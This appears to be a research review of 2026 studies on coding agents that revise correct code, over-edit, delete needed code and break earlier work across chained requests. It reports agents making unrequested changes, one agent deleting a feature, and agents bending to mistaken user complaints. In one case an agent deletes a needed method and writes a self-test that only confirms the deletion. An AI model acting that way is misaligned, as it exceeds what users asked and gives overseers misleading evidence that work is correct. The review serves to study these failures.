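Work after a first attempt looks far more valuable in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They ran ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, then rebuilt and graded the first complete solution in each run. On average, 31.9% of first solutions were correct, compared with 57.3% of final ones, a gain of 25.4 points. GPT-5.5 gained 29 points and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 28. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 40.6% to 77.2%, although its late edits seemed to do harm on SWE-bench.

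The two studies start counting at different moments, which probably explains most of the contrast. Luo and colleagues start when a solution first exists, before the agent has checked it, so their gain includes every repair that a failed check prompted. Yang and colleagues start after a check has passed. When a check failed in Luo and colleagues' runs, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, and the agents repaired about half of the errors they caught this way. An edit after a passing test usually has no such evidence behind it, and its average value is much closer to zero.

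A passing check was also weaker evidence of correctness on the terminal tasks than on SWE-bench. Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct, and 64.2% for GPT-5.5. Stopping at the first passing check would have left many wrong solutions in place.

Neither study isolates the edits a strong commercial model makes after its tests have passed. Yang and colleagues tested only open models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. The nearest evidence comes from *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, in which GPT-5.5 reviewed its own patches for 500 tasks without running tests and repaired 8 but broke 2.

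### Asking and training agents to stop

If agents could tell a correct patch from an incorrect one, they could keep the useful edits and skip the rest. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking the agent, at its first passing self-test, whether it would submit now. Qwen3.6-27B chose to submit in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. Mostly it ignored the question and issued its next checking command. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch already passed the hidden tests, about the same share as among all runs with a passing self-test. Its decision to continue was therefore almost unrelated to whether the patch needed more work.

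The standard prompt in mini-SWE-agent tells the agent to test edge cases before it finishes. The researchers replaced this with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed, but runs became only about one step shorter. They also gave the same model a fresh conversation containing only the issue, the patch and the passing test's output, and it voted to continue on 160 of 272 correct patches.

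Training had a larger effect. The researchers took Qwen3.6-27B's own runs and cut them where the tests had passed twice on the same patch. They trained the model to submit at that point and to carry on as before at earlier ones. They repeated the training six times with different random seeds and ran the resulting agents on 256 other tasks. On average, the agents cost 30% less to run and their solve rate was 1.2 points lower, with results ranging from 3.1 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The researchers again could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

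Two control experiments, graded with the original scoring, indicate how much the work before a passing test matters. Agents trained to submit at random earlier points solved 2.2% of the tasks. Other agents learned to submit at about the right time but not at a passing test, and their solve rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of agents trained to wait for the second pass.

In SWE-Agent, where late edits repair more patches, the trained agent cost 57% less than the untrained one, but its solve rate was 3.2 percentage points lower. The researchers then tried to teach it to tell a pass on a correct patch from a pass on an incorrect one. They used the training tasks' hidden tests to find the first self-test that passed on a correct patch, and trained the agent to stop there. The agent still did no better, and its solve rate was 4.5 points below the untrained agent's. It could not recognise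 the right stopping points from its own commands and their output.

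## Why do models "fix" code that has no bug?

The agents that Yang and colleagues trained could not tell a correct patch from an incorrect one, even after a test had passed. A model that reviews code without running tests has less information, and it often reports a bug whether or not there is one. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured what happens to a program when a model repeatedly looks for bugs and applies its own fixes.

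### Up to 100 rounds without a test

They took 20 problems at random from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 40 C++ solutions that users had submitted to each. The median program was about 40 lines long. Some programs were correct, meaning they passed all of their problem's hidden tests within the time limit, and some were not.

Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were asked to fix bugs over up to 100 rounds. In each round, the model received the current program with a note that it may or may not contain bugs, and returned a fixed version that became the input to the next round. The model saw no test results or record of earlier rounds. Wang-Lin and colleagues compare this to a user who approves every change blindly, or to several agents that pass code along without its history.

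The prompts also leave out the problem the program is supposed to solve, which makes the task harder than most real work. A wrong formula can look sensible to a reader who doesn't know the problem, so a low repair rate is unsurprising. The damage to correct programs is more informative, because the model could always have answered that there was nothing to fix.

The model edited in one of two formats. With whole-file edits, it wrote out the entire corrected program. With block edits, it named the most important bug and gave one search-and-replace block, which contains the exact text to find and its replacement. Coding tools such as Aider use such blocks.

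The repair rate is the chance that one round turns an incorrect program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance of the reverse. When Gemini started from correct programs and used block edits, its repair rate was 0.062 and its damage rate was 0.293. Qwen's rates were 0.041 and 0.424.

### When does another round help?

These two rates determine whether a round of revision improves a batch of programs. Suppose a share *p* of the batch is correct, the repair rate is *α* and the damage rate is *β*. After one round, the correct programs are those that were correct and survived, plus those that were incorrect and got repaired:

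*p*′ = *p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*

Subtracting *p* gives the change:

*p*′ − *p* = *α*(1 − *p*) − *βp*

The change is positive only if *p* is below the break-even share, *α*/(*α* + *β*). For Gemini's first pair of rates, this is 0.062/0.355, or 17.5%. If 100 of 1,000 programs were correct, one round would repair about 56 and damage about 29. If 600 were correct, it would repair about 25 and damage about 176.

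If every program is correct at the start, 71% are still correct after one round. In the second round, 29.3% of those break and 6.2% of the broken ones recover, which leaves 52% of all programs correct. The share falls with further rounds towards 17.5%.

These figures are approximate. The published rates are averages over all the rounds of a run, including late rounds on heavily edited code, so the damage rate in the first round could be higher or lower than 0.293. The calculation also assumes that every correct program is equally likely to be broken. But the models ran at temperature 0, where a model gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a program left unchanged once will stay unchanged in every later round. The real curve should therefore level off sooner.

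The table shows the rates at temperature 0. The break-even shares are calculated from them.

| Model and edit format | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, blocks | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17.5% |
| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 19.5% |
| Qwen, blocks | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 8.8% |
| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 13.9% |
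| Gemini, blocks | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58.0% |
| Qwen, blocks | Incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 | 0.9% |
| Qwen, whole file | Incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23.2% |

Repair exceeded damage in only one row, where Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out incorrect. Qwen's damage rates in the last two rows are uncertain, probably because only programs that became correct could be damaged, and few of its incorrect programs did.

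With block edits, both models repaired incorrect programs at a higher rate when the run had started from a correct program. The models had broken those programs themselves, so some of the "repairs" probably just undid the damage.

At temperature 0.7, where answers vary by chance, the rates were mostly lower than at temperature 0, but damage still exceeded repair in all eight pairs. Some of the drop probably comes from the counting, because a run at temperature 0 stopped as soon as a version repeated, while a run at 0.7 could continue for many rounds without changes.

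The break-even condition applies to any reviser, including a much better one. If half of the first drafts are correct, revision helps when the repair rate is higher than the damage rate. If 90% are correct, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the damage rate. A model that writes better first drafts therefore has to be a more accurate reviser too, or revision will break more drafts than it repairs.

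### Fixes that undo each other

At temperature 0, a model that returns to an earlier version of the program will repeat the same edits forever. Wang-Lin and colleagues call this a cycle if the program keeps changing, and a fixed point if it stays the same.

In one two-round cycle, Gemini edited a program that measures the domain part of an address. The first edit changed the length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, and the second changed it back. Each time, Gemini confidently explained why the old line was wrong, but neither explanation matched its edit. The first concluded that the length should be `l - k + 1`, the expression its edit removed, and the second criticised that same expression, which its edit restored.

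Some cycles contain only correct programs, some only incorrect ones, and some both. In a mixed cycle of two rounds, the program alternates between correct and incorrect, so whether the final version works depends on whether the harness stops after an even or odd number of rounds.

A fixed point doesn't always mean that the model found nothing wrong. With block edits, the model could reach one by answering "None", searching for text that wasn't in the program, filling its answer with repeated comments, or replacing a passage with an identical copy. In one case of identical replacement, Gemini reported that a `break` statement was in the wrong place, then wrote the same lines again as the fix.

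Block edits led to more cycles, longer cycles and more rounds before a run settled than whole-file rewrites did. One likely reason is that some changes take two matching edits. With only one edit per round, the next round starts from a half-changed program with no record of the plan, whereas a whole-file rewrite can change both places at once. Wang-Lin and colleagues also suggest that a model may have learned only one of the many correct ways to write a program. It can produce that version when it rewrites the file, but with block edits it has to work on someone else's version, which can look wrong just because it is different.

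Block edits also included a short passage of reasoning, while whole-file edits did not, so the reasoning could have caused the cycles. The researchers checked this by asking for the same reasoning before a whole-file edit, and they attribute the cycles to the blocks.

Stronger models have also done worse when writing patches than when rewriting whole programs, but by a smaller margin. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave three models programs that people had deliberately broken. OpenAI's o4-mini fixed 66.1% of them when it rewrote the whole program and 55.1% when it wrote a patch. The researchers attribute the gap to formatting mistakes and patches that did not apply. The two formats did about equally well on some other sets of bugs.

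### A "buggy code" direction inside a model

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the source of the false alarms inside Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the model to answer Y if a program had a bug and N if it didn't, and kept the programs for which it gave one letter a probability above 90%. They then averaged the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes, at the last position of the prompt, separately for the Y programs and the N programs. Subtracting the N average from the Y average gave one direction per layer.

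A program's position along this direction predicted the verdict fairly well in the early and middle layers and almost perfectly from about layer 19. Between layers 19 and 22, the direction was no more similar to the one that makes the model output Y instead of N than random directions would be. This suggests that its accuracy in those layers doesn't come simply from the model preparing its next word, which here was Y or N.

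They then steered the model by adding a multiple of the layer-22 direction to its activations while it worked. Steering against the direction stopped the bug-fixing loop completely, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect program got repaired. Steering along it made the loop run slightly longer, until the model began to search for code that wasn't in the file.

Two toy examples show the effect on single answers. Steered towards "buggy", the model said in one sentence that a working "Hello, World!" program was correct and that it contained a bug. Steered the other way, it said the text was correct in a program that prints "Hello, Word!".

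The direction therefore seems to control how readily this model reports a bug, whether or not the bug is real. That fits how the researchers built it, since they sorted programs by the model's verdict and not by whether the code worked. Turning the direction down lowers the repair rate along with the damage rate. Doing so could still help where nearly all the code is already correct and there is little to repair. The evidence comes from one small model released in 2024, and nobody has shown that larger models have a similar direction.

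### Critics that make work worse

Many systems add a critic, a model call meant to find faults in the work so far. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a data-processing program. Before the system writes any code, a critic reviews the plan, and the system revises it until only minor criticisms remain.

When Khurana switched off the critic on 100 simple database questions, using the model DeepSeek-3.2, the pass rate rose from 61% to 68%. Without the system's code-repair rounds, switching off the critic raised the pass rate from 59% to 64%. According to Khurana, the critic raised unusual cases, such as a filter that returns no rows, and the model introduced errors when it rewrote the code to handle them. Questions that depend on exact filtering, such as comparisons and rankings, suffered most.

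In three repeated runs, the system scored 60%, 60% and 64%, so gains of 5 and 7 points are only slightly larger than the usual variation. The critic also reviewed plans, not code. Khurana recommends keeping the critic for complex tasks, but the comparison covers only simple ones.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that the wording of a request can lead models to report bugs in correct code. They gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description, using a correct and a buggy version for each of more than 700 tasks. One prompt asked for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

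On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. The rate rose to 58.5% when it had to explain its answer and 73.2% when it also had to offer a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. The longer prompts also made both models less likely to accept buggy programs, so the models became stricter rather than more accurate.

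Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed a flaw in the logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, it cited a requirement that the description did not contain, and in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as counting one step too many. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Someone could therefore check most of these false alarms by running the code.

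They tested this by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overruled the model's rejection. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. This somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the check used the benchmark's own tests, and a reviewer of new code would rarely have tests that good.

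### Newer models and automated reviewers

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but recent models also edit correct code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked agents to review pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and fix any problems the changes introduced. Five of the pull requests had no defect, and each model worked on each of them five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of these runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, edited the code in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%.

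Haiku and Sonnet still edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs each when Wynter gave them comments from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot. When a rule-based checker reported no problems, the agents changed nothing in any of 75 runs. But those agents were told to fix the checker's findings, and there were none, while the others were asked broadly to look for problems. Wynter's company also sells the checker. The study covered only five pull requests, and apart from the deletions, it doesn't show that the edits to correct code broke anything.

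Agents make similar mistakes when a person reports a bug that doesn't exist. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave five recent models 200 bug reports about problems that had already been fixed. The agents made unwanted code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first reduced these changes, but they then also left code alone when the earlier fix was incomplete.

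*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) studies conversations in which users complain about working code. Standard agents edited source files after more than half of these mistaken complaints. When agents wrote down what they had already tested and then replied, such edits fell by 38% to 60%. Telling agents to stand firm was a worse remedy, because one model then ignored 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. Like steering, a general instruction to edit less also suppresses useful repairs.

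Models raise far fewer false alarms when the review task is narrower. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models judge 90 agent-written patches for Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The models were given the original issue, could run code, and were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. They did not have to fix anything.

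Of the 35 correct patches, Opus 5.5 rejected 2 at each of three effort settings, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected 2 or 3. The same Sonnet model edited every one of Wynter's correct pull requests. Most of the false alarms were about behaviour that the developers' own fix shares. But Opus also accepted 45% to 67% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require what the stricter test checks.

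At medium effort, Opus, a strong reviewer, caught 53% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. If every rejection led to a rewrite that repaired a wrong patch or ruined a correct one, review would repair as many patches as it ruined when roughly 90% were already correct. About 83% of the Django patches that pass SWE-bench's tests also pass the stricter ones, so review would raise the share of correct patches by about 4 points. Real rewrites would repair less and ruin less than this assumes. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own patches, it also repaired more than it broke.

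Some of the bugs that models report in working code are real. *PROBE* (2026) had ten models search whole projects for bugs and compared their reports with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. The models found at most 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and most of their reports didn't match any of them. But a panel of AI judges considered most of the reports to be real bugs, often small ones such as a wrong comparison. The judges may share the models' bias towards finding fault, but tests also miss bugs, and maintainers may not be interested in fixing minor ones. Some edits that seem pointless when judged by hidden tests may therefore be small improvements.

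### Repair driven by a failing test

Models repair code much better when they can see how it fails. Choi and colleagues gave models the task description and a program known to be wrong, with or without the output of the failing tests. The table shows the share of programs that GPT-5.2 fixed, out of 127 in each group.

| Source of the bug | Without test output | With test output |
|---|---|---|
| Person, in a working program | 67.7% | 67.7% |
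| Person, editing a model's faulty program | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 19.7% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.3% | 50.4% |

Test output made no difference for bugs that people had planted in working programs, perhaps because a small, local mistake stands out in code that is otherwise right. It helped most with errors that models had made themselves, which are the kind an agent usually has to fix. Every program in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment measured only repair, not how often models break correct code.

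*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on short Python problems. If a solution failed its tests, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five attempts in all. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on a second set of problems. Most of the gain came in the first two repair rounds. Models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, and only about 45% of cases where the program ran but gave the wrong answer.

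The loop ended as soon as a solution passed, so the model could never edit a correct program. The damage rate was therefore zero and the break-even share 100%, and a round could only help or do nothing. The models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested had no signal that a solution had passed, so they had to decide for themselves whether a program was finished.

Khurana's system revises code through both a critic and repair rounds, which respond to errors from running the code. The repair rounds raised the pass rate by 2 points with the critic on and by 4 points with it off, while the critic lowered it by 5 to 7 points. The gains from repair are within the usual variation between runs.

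Arimbur's loop is safe because the same tests end the loop and grade the result. An agent in a real project has only the tests it writes itself, and a faulty test can fail on correct code and prompt the agent to "fix" that code.

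## How much do agents change that nobody asked for?

Even when an agent fixes a real bug, its patch often contains changes that the fix did not need. These changes are hard to count because most tasks have several good solutions and nobody knows the smallest one. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by planting the bugs themselves.

### Measuring against a known smallest fix

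Researchers took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with tests, and planted one or two small bugs in each working solution, such as `<` in place of `<=`. They kept a function only if it then failed its tests. The smallest fix reverses the planted change. In half of the functions it changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and it never changes more than two lines.

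The edit distance *d* between two versions is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Excess edit distance compares the model's repair with the smallest fix:

excess = *d*(model's repair, buggy code) − *d*(smallest fix, buggy code)

Zhu and colleagues also measure cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. The score rises by one point for each loop or branch, one more for each level of nesting around it, and one for each run of conditions joined by `and` or by `or`. Added complexity is the score of the model's repair minus the score of the smallest fix.

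In an invented example, a function sums the sensor readings above a limit, but its condition says `<` where it should say `>`. A model repairs it like this:

```diff
+if not readings:
+    return 0
 total = 0
 for x in readings:
-    if x < limit:
+    if x is not None and x > limit:
         total += x
 return total
```

The buggy code has 18 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one, a distance of 1/18, or 0.056. The model's version has 29 tokens and differs from the buggy code by 12. It makes the same replacement, then adds six tokens to check for an empty list and five to check for a missing reading. Its distance is 12/29, or 0.414, an excess of 0.358 over the smallest fix. The smallest fix has a complexity score of 3, with one point for the loop and two for the condition inside it. The model's version has a score of 5, so it adds 2.

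The empty-list check has no effect, because the loop already returns 0 for an empty list. The other check makes the function silently skip a missing reading, which used to stop the program with an error.

### Passing the tests with a rewritten function

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model settings, many of them the same model with and without extended reasoning. Repairs that passed the tests had an average excess of 0.195, or roughly 30 unnecessary tokens for a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average length.

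The table shows some of the models with reasoning on. The first figure in each cell is for a plain request to fix the function, and the second is for the same request plus an instruction to preserve the original code.

| Model | Functions repaired | Excess distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% → 92.0% | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% → 93.0% | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
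| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% → 87.8% | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% → 87.7% | 0.14 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% → 83.3% | 0.30 → 0.16 | 1.02 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% → 81.0% | 0.39 → 0.23 | 2.31 → 1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% → 78.5% | 0.44 → 0.23 | 3.83 → 2.18 |

GPT-5.5 repaired more than four in five functions, but its excess distance was four times that of Opus 4.7. In one function that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the input, converted data types and resampled a curve. Its version passes the same five tests as the one-line fix.

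An auditor checked 100 of the large passing repairs, found unnecessary changes in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and could not decide on 4. In a separate set of 530 large repairs, about two thirds added broad checks or fallbacks, a similar share solved the whole problem again instead of patching the existing code, and about a third changed the function's output or side effects.

The plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function". "Complete" could reasonably be read as permission to add things, which may account for some of the excess.

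### Asking for small edits, and training for them

The preservation instruction added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to that request. Across the 50 settings, it reduced the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in every setting, and reduced added complexity by 26.6%. The share of functions repaired rose by 2.3 points on average and increased in 40 of the 50 settings.

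In the bug-report experiments described earlier, telling agents to be more cautious also suppressed repairs they should have made. Here, an instruction to stay close to the original increased repairs, but it also hinted at the answer, because every function had a bug and the correct version was always within a few tokens of the buggy one. The gain may not carry over to bugs that need a larger change.

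Telling models to make minimal edits does not entirely prevent unnecessary changes. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), all nine models in the main comparison were told to make minimal edits to programs with planted one-line bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs, but only about 40% of its edits were needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often, and 72% of its edits were needed.

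Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. After ordinary fine-tuning on minimal fixes, the model repaired 93% of programs with bug types from the training data, but only 46% of programs with other bug types. Its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, worked better. A passing repair received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess distance, and a failing one received −0.2, so a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a wrong one. The trained model repaired 78% of programs with unfamiliar bug types, with an average excess of 0.05, and maintained its general coding score. On real Java bugs, its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, but it repaired only 7% of them, about the same share as before training.

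### Patches in whole projects

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* covers 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers did, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). Outside test files, agents changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

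The researchers removed each block of a patch in turn, reran the hidden tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'.

A stricter check reverses that comparison. For each unneeded block, a model wrote small scripts that called the changed code with and without the block, and the researchers ran the same scripts on the developers' version. If the block made the program behave as the developers' version does, they counted it as needed. The unneeded share fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. But this check favours developers, because their own version is the standard, so any block of theirs that affects behaviour automatically counts as needed.

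The amount of unneeded code varies more between models than between agents and developers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left about 3.6 times as many unneeded code blocks per task.

The lost fixes described earlier come mainly from agents working too long, but most of this unneeded code is already there when the agent's self-tests first pass. The researchers rebuilt patches as they stood at that point and found that 71% of the code blocks were needed, compared with 70% in the final versions. Stopping the agent at the first pass would therefore barely reduce the excess.

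### Deleting code that is still in use

An agent can also go beyond a request by removing too much. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 clean-up tasks built from 34 Python projects. The researchers put code that the developers had deleted back into a newer version, where it made tests fail. The agent had to find and remove this obsolete code, on average 257 lines across 16 files, and keep everything the current version needs.

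The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23% of the 200 tasks. In 113 of the tasks, at least one test file still passed before the clean-up, so a regression was possible. The seven models made 791 runs on those tasks, and in 115 of them (about one in seven) a passing test file failed afterwards. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent had also repaired at least one failing file, so repairs did not mean that the rest of the project was safe.

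An agent running Kimi K3 was working on explainshell, a tool that explains command-line instructions, when it deleted a method that the current version still needs. It then wrote a self-test that checked only that the method was gone, so the test passed without showing whether the deletion was right. A hidden test that had passed before the edit failed because it called the missing method.

Yuan and colleagues then gave three models a 40-task subset with a general request to repair the project, without mentioning obsolete code. The share of obsolete lines the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 15% of the tasks, the same as before. Agents therefore tend to leave obsolete code in place and work around it when nobody asks them to delete it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) describes the same tendency in bug fixes. When researchers added tests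 to 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks to check that fixes removed the code they should, the pass rate of four models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%.

### Three costs of an unrequested edit

The most obvious harm is broken behaviour, and tests catch only some of it. GPT-5.5 repaired a function that was supposed to write one record per line, but its version wrote all the records as a single list. The tests passed, although any program that reads the file line by line would probably fail. In the Copilot runs, removing an unneeded block changed what the program did in 89% of the cases checked, for example by altering which inputs raise an error.

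An edit that breaks nothing still takes time to review. Someone has to read GPT-5.4's 60 lines to find that one would have been enough. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs and found the one with the smaller excess distance easier to review in 95% of the cases they could decide. They did not time their reviews, so the difference in minutes is unknown.

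Even a short, correct edit can also take a design decision away from the developer. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes grading rules that treat the question "Why is this slow?" as a request for a diagnosis. An agent that responds by rewriting the function skips the step where the developer decides whether the diagnosis is right and the change is worth making. In the sensor example, whether a missing reading should stop the program is the same kind of decision. Editing code that has no bug, as the models in the previous section often did, can cause all three problems without fixing anything.

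### When the smallest patch is the wrong one

Some requests need a wide edit. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that reads schedules for recurring jobs. The request was to make it work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, replaced it only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that request and the next.

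Later, new code elsewhere in the file used `xrange`. On the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests for an unrelated request then failed because the name was undefined. The agent could not have foreseen that code, which its authors wrote with the developers' definition in place. But the original request concerned the whole module, and the agent fixed only the part under test. The next section covers how often such damage occurs over a series of requests.

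Developers also complain about patches that are too narrow. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) reports that Claude Code tended to look for the smallest patch that satisfied the current tests when it should have reconsidered the design.

Cutting down a finished patch can break it, too. In the Copilot study, researchers removed every code block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. Asking the agent to justify each change and drop those it couldn't justify broke 1.8% of patches but removed only about a third of the unneeded code.

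Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) found in *Refine After Generation* that existing ways of shrinking patches, including prompts, reduced the number of solved tasks by 49 to 217 across four repair systems. They trained a separate model to rewrite finished patches more concisely. The average patch went from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger, and the systems solved at least as many tasks as before.

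Extra tests should be considered separately from other unrequested changes, because a reviewer may be glad to have them. When researchers planted artificial bugs in code the Copilot agent had patched, the tests the agent had added caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

Stating the scope of a change clearly might reduce both unnecessary and missed edits. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a 40-task pilot in which agents were told explicitly what role each part of the project had in the change. Unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22, missed edits fell from 62 to 34, and acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18. Some of that gain may come from showing the agent where to look, which a developer can do only after working out where the change belongs.

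## How often does a new request break earlier work?

The narrow `xrange` fix in the schedule-reading project passed its tests and caused problems only when later code needed what the fix had left out. An experiment that gives an agent one task on developers' code cannot detect this kind of damage. To measure it, researchers let an agent keep working on its own code, and they rerun the old tests after every request.

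### Twenty requests on the same code

Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request comes from a point where developers changed the code and its tests together. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each description from the new tests and the developers' notes, without seeing the developers' code. The median description has 493 words, and the median solution changes 73 lines. The developers' own changes pass every hidden test at every point in a chain, so an agent can meet all 20 requests without breaking any of them.

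The agent works on one copy of the project throughout, but each request arrives in a new conversation. The agent edits and tests the code, then submits it. A separate grader runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests, except those that a later request has made obsolete. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

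Cuadron and Gupta call a submission a silent miss if it fails a test for the new request, and they count regressions separately. Each of ten models attempted every chain eight times, and the table shows averages over those attempts.

| Model | Chains with a regression | Chains with all tests passing at the end | Chains with no miss or regression at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.9% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
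| Claude Opus 5 | 28.1% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.1% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.1% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.8% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.5% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.2% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.4% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |

In nearly one chain in four, even the best model broke something that worked. Among the models' first attempts at each request, 2.5% of submissions (1,403 of 55,545) did so.

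Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in those attempts passed again later, typically one or two requests after they broke. The agents tested their work before 97% of submissions, but this helped very little. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

A model re-examined the doubtful failures and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to the benchmark, because a hidden test was stricter than the description or conflicted with it. No person checked those labels. Many of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code when their first chain begins, so the rates may not carry over to large projects.

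### Agents that undo their own work

The first failure in a chain is the easiest to interpret, because everything before it worked. Of the 1,645 first failures, 731 (44%) included a regression. In 85% of those regressions, the broken test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own work. The most recent request with a broken test was typically three requests back, and in 35% of the regressions it was at least five back.

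Much of this imbalance probably arises because the agent can run the project's original tests but not the hidden tests for the requests it is given. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the project, two models completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often.

One regression happened in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for the decorators `@app.command`, `@app.argument` and `@app.option`, which are markers placed above a function that change how the program treats it. `@app.argument` or `@app.option` had to register the function as a command even when used alone. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly.

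Request 9 was to make the three decorators work when stacked on one function, with `@app.command` completing the registration. The description did not cover a decorator used alone. Before editing, the agent searched the project's history for "prior compatibility expectations". It saw that the latest commit had added the decorators and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit contained the agent's own work on request 8, done in a conversation it could no longer see.

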